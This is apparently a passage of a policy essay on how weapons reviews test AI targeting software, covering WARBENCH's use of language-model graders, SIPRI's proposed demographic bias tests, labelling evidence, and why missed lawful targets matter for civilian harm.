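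In *WARBENCH*, military lawyers write the marking criteria, which is an improvement on old strike records. But three of the nine language models tested also apply those criteria. They may be lenient towards answers that resemble their own, although checklists reduce the scope for this.

Armies can reduce the label problem by using evidence that did not influence the original strike, such as hospital records, employers' accounts and interviews with families. Reviewers should judge each case without seeing what the software recommended. They should also be able to answer "unknown", so that testers can calculate the error rate twice, once counting these people as civilians and once leaving them out. If the two rates differ widely, the test cannot support much confidence either way. Where states disagree about who is a fighter, testers can report results under each definition.

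### Should weapons reviews include a bias test?

SIPRI suggests that reviewers test for discriminatory outputs across demographic groups, or require training data from several settings. The best argument for this is that an army is legally responsible for errors it could have foreseen, and if a review finds a gap before the first strike, the army will find it very hard to plead ignorance later. A review also comes when the software is still fairly easy to change.

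Testing faces practical obstacles. Many military systems rely on general-purpose models from private companies, whose developers may not know where an army will use them. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but SIPRI could not establish how widely other states share that view. Reviewers may also have data on too few people from each group to measure differences between groups. The law gives no figure for an acceptable gap, so a reviewer who needs a pass mark may be tempted to choose parity, and software that performs equally badly for everyone could then pass.

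The proposal is still worth adopting if the bias test is for diagnosing faults and restricting use. If reviewers find that a weapon fails to recognize children, they can forbid its use in residential areas until the developers fix it. Whether the weapon can be lawful at all should depend on its errors against all protected people in each setting, whatever their group. Most of SIPRI's experts would also keep AI-enabled autonomous weapons out of populated areas, because the more a place changes, the harder it is to collect representative data.

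SIPRI leaves missed lawful targets out of its analysis, which makes sense in a study of harm to civilians but is harder to accept in testing. Software that marks almost nothing will have few false positives, so a tester who ignores missed targets cannot tell it from good software. It may also become harmful, since commanders who get too few targets may lower the cut-off, as the officer B. said happened with Lavender.

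Missed targets can also reveal a fault that endangers civilians. The weapon in SIPRI's example, which overlooks female combatants, may have learned to treat being male as a sign of being a fighter. If so, it will also mark unarmed men as targets, and the missed women may be the first evidence of the fault that testers see.
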